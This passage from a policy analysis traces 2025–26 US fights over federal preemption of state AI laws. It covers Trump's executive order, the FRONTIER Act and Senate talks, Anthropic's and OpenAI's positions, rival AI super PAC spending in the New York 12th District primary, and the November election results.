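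Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and directed officials to withhold some BEAD broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". California had up to $1.8 billion at stake. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would override state rules except those on children's safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. The Markup reported that Andreessen Horowitz had urged him to restrict state regulation and celebrated the signing.

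Overriding state law takes an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in March. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Since Congress had passed no general AI statute, the government needed other grounds, such as the burden on interstate commerce, an argument the pork ruling had made harder to win. The president also cannot attach whatever conditions he likes to federal grants, because Congress controls the terms of spending.

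The order had produced modest results by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Neither the commission's theory nor the task force had yet led to a court ruling.

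Colorado is the best evidence that pressure on states could work without a moratorium. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 while its legislators argued over changes, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

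Other states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the first serious federal alternative appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

That alternative came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could have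 cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CAISI would also have licensed outside auditors to examine the companies.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", whereas Obernolte now accepts substantial federal duties and Trahan accepts broad preemption. Bullock traces the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Trahan gave the same reason for supporting the bill. On 12 June the administration used export controls in a way that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from public use. After that, companies had their own reason to want a law, which could at least give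 them notice and a way to appeal.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good. His objection rests on how judges read preemption clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule for companies that operate children's chatbots if the only realistic way to comply was to retrain the model. The draft would also have blocked future state laws for three years, during which the technology was likely to change a great deal.

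Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety-focused group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but, like Carson, opposed its preemption of state laws.

The sponsors revised the frontier provisions within seven weeks and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. The summary suggests a much narrower scope than Bullock found in the earlier draft.

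| State rules | House moratorium, 2025 | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's rules on consequential decisions | No enforcement for ten years | 2026 replacement almost certainly falls | Survive |
| California's training-data disclosures | No enforcement for ten years | Fall for three years | Probably survive |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Most fall, unless criminal or general in scope | Uncertain | Survive |
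| Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 | No enforcement for ten years | Fall; similar federal duties apply | Fall; stronger federal duties apply |

The federal rules offered in exchange also expanded. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would need a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could go to court.

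This is closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than anything the industry's allies offered in 2025. It still differs from a licence because a developer could go ahead unless the government found a danger and was ready to defend that finding.

In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A gap is a practical concern because the government would have 180 days to write some of the main rules. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

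In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also preempt state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes these terms from a Reuters report, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have. Even so, Cruz's position had changed considerably since May 2025, when he invited Altman to condemn "prior approval" of AI.

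By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### The companies' responses and the new Congress

OpenAI had asked for much of this bargain in its June 2026 blueprint, two days before the House draft appeared. The blueprint let developers make the final decision on whether to release a model, and the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft went further on that point.

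There is less evidence about other developers. Trahan's collection of praise for the FRONTIER Act quotes researchers, think tanks and advocacy groups but no AI developer. This does not show that developers oppose the bill, because Trahan's office chose whom to quote. Microsoft and Meta supported a moratorium without federal duties, but that does not show whether they would accept such duties in exchange for preemption.

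The November elections changed who will set those terms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Athena Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Cruz will then lose his committee chairmanship, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Trump will still be able to veto bills that Congress passes.

On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast. This would set a national minimum but give the industry little of the uniformity it had been seeking since 2025, because companies could still face stricter rules in California or New York. Someone would also have to decide which state laws counted as more protective.

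## Anthropic's dissent and the contest between two super PAC networks

Unlike several of its largest competitors, Anthropic publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium. By the 2026 elections, the dispute had become a contest between two super PAC networks, one with money from Anthropic and the other with money from OpenAI's president. Still, like much of the industry, Anthropic prefers one federal standard to fifty state ones. It differs mainly on what Congress must enact before overriding the states.

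### Anthropic's terms for preemption

Anthropic at first offered to support SB 1047 only if Scott Wiener amended it. Its main objections were that a new state office would issue prescriptive guidance and that the state could enforce the bill before any harm occurred. Partly in response, legislators removed the office from the bill and narrowed the enforcement powers. On 21 August 2024, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, Dario Amodei gave it lukewarm support in a letter to Governor Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". Amodei still disliked parts of the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred.

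Amodei disagreed with OpenAI more clearly about who should regulate AI. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a federal matter. Amodei accepted that federal regulation might be best in theory, but he doubted Congress would act in time, since he expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years.

Anthropic answered the White House's call for AI policy proposals on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI, and did not mention preemption. Anthropic (2025) asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop its own tests for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. It said that developers should have to test their models "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks, and that the government should first build the capacity to gather that evidence. In July 2023,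 Amodei had told senators that powerful new models should have to pass tests and audits before release. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was therefore asking for less in March 2025 than it had in 2023, though it sought no protection from state law.

Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June 2025 and warned that the country could end up with neither state action nor a national policy, according to *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. He wanted a federal law requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he would have let states pass disclosure rules until a federal standard replaced them. At the time, he would apparently have accepted preemption if it came with a federal transparency law.

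On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the California bill that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic repeated that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but argued that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. The bill would require few changes at Anthropic, which said that it and many of its competitors already followed most of the required practices. It wanted them made compulsory so that companies would not abandon them under competitive pressure.

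Anthropic asked for much more in 2026. On 10 June, six days after Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft bill, it called on Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) set out what such a law should contain. Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review. The government would also need some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

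Even in return for all this, Anthropic would let Congress preempt only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. A developer that complied with the federal law could still face claims under other state laws. OpenAI had requested almost the reverse in March 2025, proposing liability protection for companies that volunteered to work with the government.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, called for stronger powers to block models than "existing proposals in Congress" offered, but named no bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks later, came closer to Anthropic's terms on both the power to suspend models and the scope of preemption. But those terms are hard to apply to any particular bill, because Anthropic listed several ways to block or deter dangerous models, from fines to bans on release, and suggested that policymakers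 could start with a lighter approach. The company could therefore cite the document for or against a fairly strong bill.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

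Anthropic is very unlikely to be responsible for most of that year's state AI bills, because few concerned frontier models. Its influence is clearer on frontier safety legislation, where it proposed changes to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53.

A week later, Amodei (2025) answered the complaint about start-ups in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Start-ups were also among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". He added that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's spending package, the moratorium, and still preferred a uniform federal approach.

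This is a good answer for small companies but, like Altman's similar assurance in 2023, it does not cover a rival that grows past the threshold. But Anthropic later proposed giving the government the power to block frontier models, and its own would be among the first affected. Either commercial advantage or concern about safety could explain much of what Anthropic has asked for, so its requests alone cannot show which mattered more.

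### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the larger of the two networks at its launch, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, and that it runs one arm for each party. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million and were expected to double it.

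Andreessen Horowitz had opposed AI licensing from the start, so its support for Leading the Future was consistent with its earlier position. Brockman helped run OpenAI, whose chief executive had proposed licensing, but he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI itself gave nothing to any super PAC. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) also says that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had any insight into its operations, and that "[n]o outside political group speaks for OpenAI."

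Brockman's donations are therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's policy. The company published its blueprint for mandatory federal audits a day after that statement, while Leading the Future was spending millions against a legislator who had written a frontier safety law. The donations do show that one of OpenAI's most senior executives was willing to fund a campaign against state regulation.

Anthropic's involvement was more direct because the company itself paid. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a non-profit founded by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group's priorities included transparency about frontier models, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that the group had ties to two super PACs,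 one for each party, which planned to back candidates who supported AI safeguards. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year.

Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million in July and stated that both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. It probably doesn't limit what the network can do overall, because Anthropic's donations can pay for education and leave other donors' money free for campaigning. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action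 says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had announced only $20 million by then.

### The race for New York's 12th District

The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores had co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law and the kind of law Leading the Future wants Congress to override. As a congressman, he could have voted on whether to do so.

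Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would defend them. He also doubted that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic had not supported state laws.

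Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that by 19 February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages attacking Bores, and that Public First's Democratic arm had entered the race with $450,000. Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million. Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, and Rogelberg puts spending by all the AI safety groups that supported him at $19 million. OpenAI contributed none of the two sides' combined $27 million, and Anthropic has said that its donations could not be used on candidates, although Rogelberg's headline attributes the full amount to the two companies.

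Micah Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Public First lost despite outspending its opponents by almost two to one. On election night, Lasher told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation.

It is also unclear whether either side's money affected the result. Lasher was the favourite and had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who contributed $10 million. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, says Leading the Future "successfully campaigned" against Bores, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

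The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians. It showed that sponsoring an AI bill could attract $8 million in hostile spending, but also more than twice as much in support. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June alone, and its organisers told Axios that donors were reacting to the spending against candidates who favoured regulation.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

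OpenAI's staff objected to Leading the Future for weeks before the primary. At a meeting in May, employees questioned Chris Lehane about the company's relationship with the super PAC. Some saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said in an interview that month that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon showed employees a preview of OpenAI's statement distancing itself from the super PAC before the company published it on 1 June.

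Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future had become such a distraction for them. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had told the *New York Times* in February that it expected a second $25 million by the end of March. Brockman never announced the change, which the newspaper revealed on 30 September.

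Brockman wrote the message almost two weeks before Bores lost, so he was not reacting to the election result. His words and the timing both suggest pressure from staff, although he also faced criticism from outside the company. He did not say that he had changed his mind about state AI laws, and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million.

The dispute continued after his message. In July a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns for stronger AI rules. By September some Democrats also regarded Leading the Future as a liability. About 100 campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject its money, Yildirim reports.

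Altman joined the retreat in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. As Stan reports the remark, though, it was about whether the spending worked. Altman could believe it was not working and still want Congress to override state laws, as OpenAI had proposed in June.

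### The November results

Leading the Future did badly in the general election's competitive races. Its largest expenditure supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reports that two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

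Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan.

Published totals for the whole election differ widely because they cover different groups and dates.

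| Reported by | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, from the publication Transformer | AI super PACs on both sides, to late June 2026 | More than $50 million, of which nearly $28 million came from groups favouring stronger safeguards |
| Stan, from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch | AI super PACs, whole election cycle, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| White | Cryptocurrency and AI groups together, whole election cycle | $250 million |

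White found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by 4 November, and $28.3 million on the winning side. The $74.7 million is the largest total but the least useful for judging the AI industry's spending, because more than $64 million of it came from the crypto industry and went into a single Senate race in Ohio.

Counting victories can overstate a group's influence. In *Election results*, White reports that crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But White also says they gave fairly small sums to many candidates who were near-certain to win, which builds loyalty and improves a group's record without necessarily changing who gets elected.

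The results also reveal little about what voters think of preemption. Republicans lost ground across the country, and the losers included candidates backed by Public First and by Leading the Future. In Manhattan, where the networks spent most heavily against each other, the top two candidates both favoured regulating AI. Few people were likely to be voting on AI. When Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

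The results are better evidence that candidates can support AI regulation and still win despite wealthy opposition, as Lasher and Rutinel both did. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is strong evidence of local opposition to building them, but a person can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills without having a view on frontier safety laws.

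Opinion polls give only limited evidence of whether voters want Congress to override state AI laws, and the United States has no national referendums in which they could vote on the question directly. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Anthropic cited another poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. People with those views could want strict state laws or a strict federal law that replaces them, and Anthropic has argued for both.
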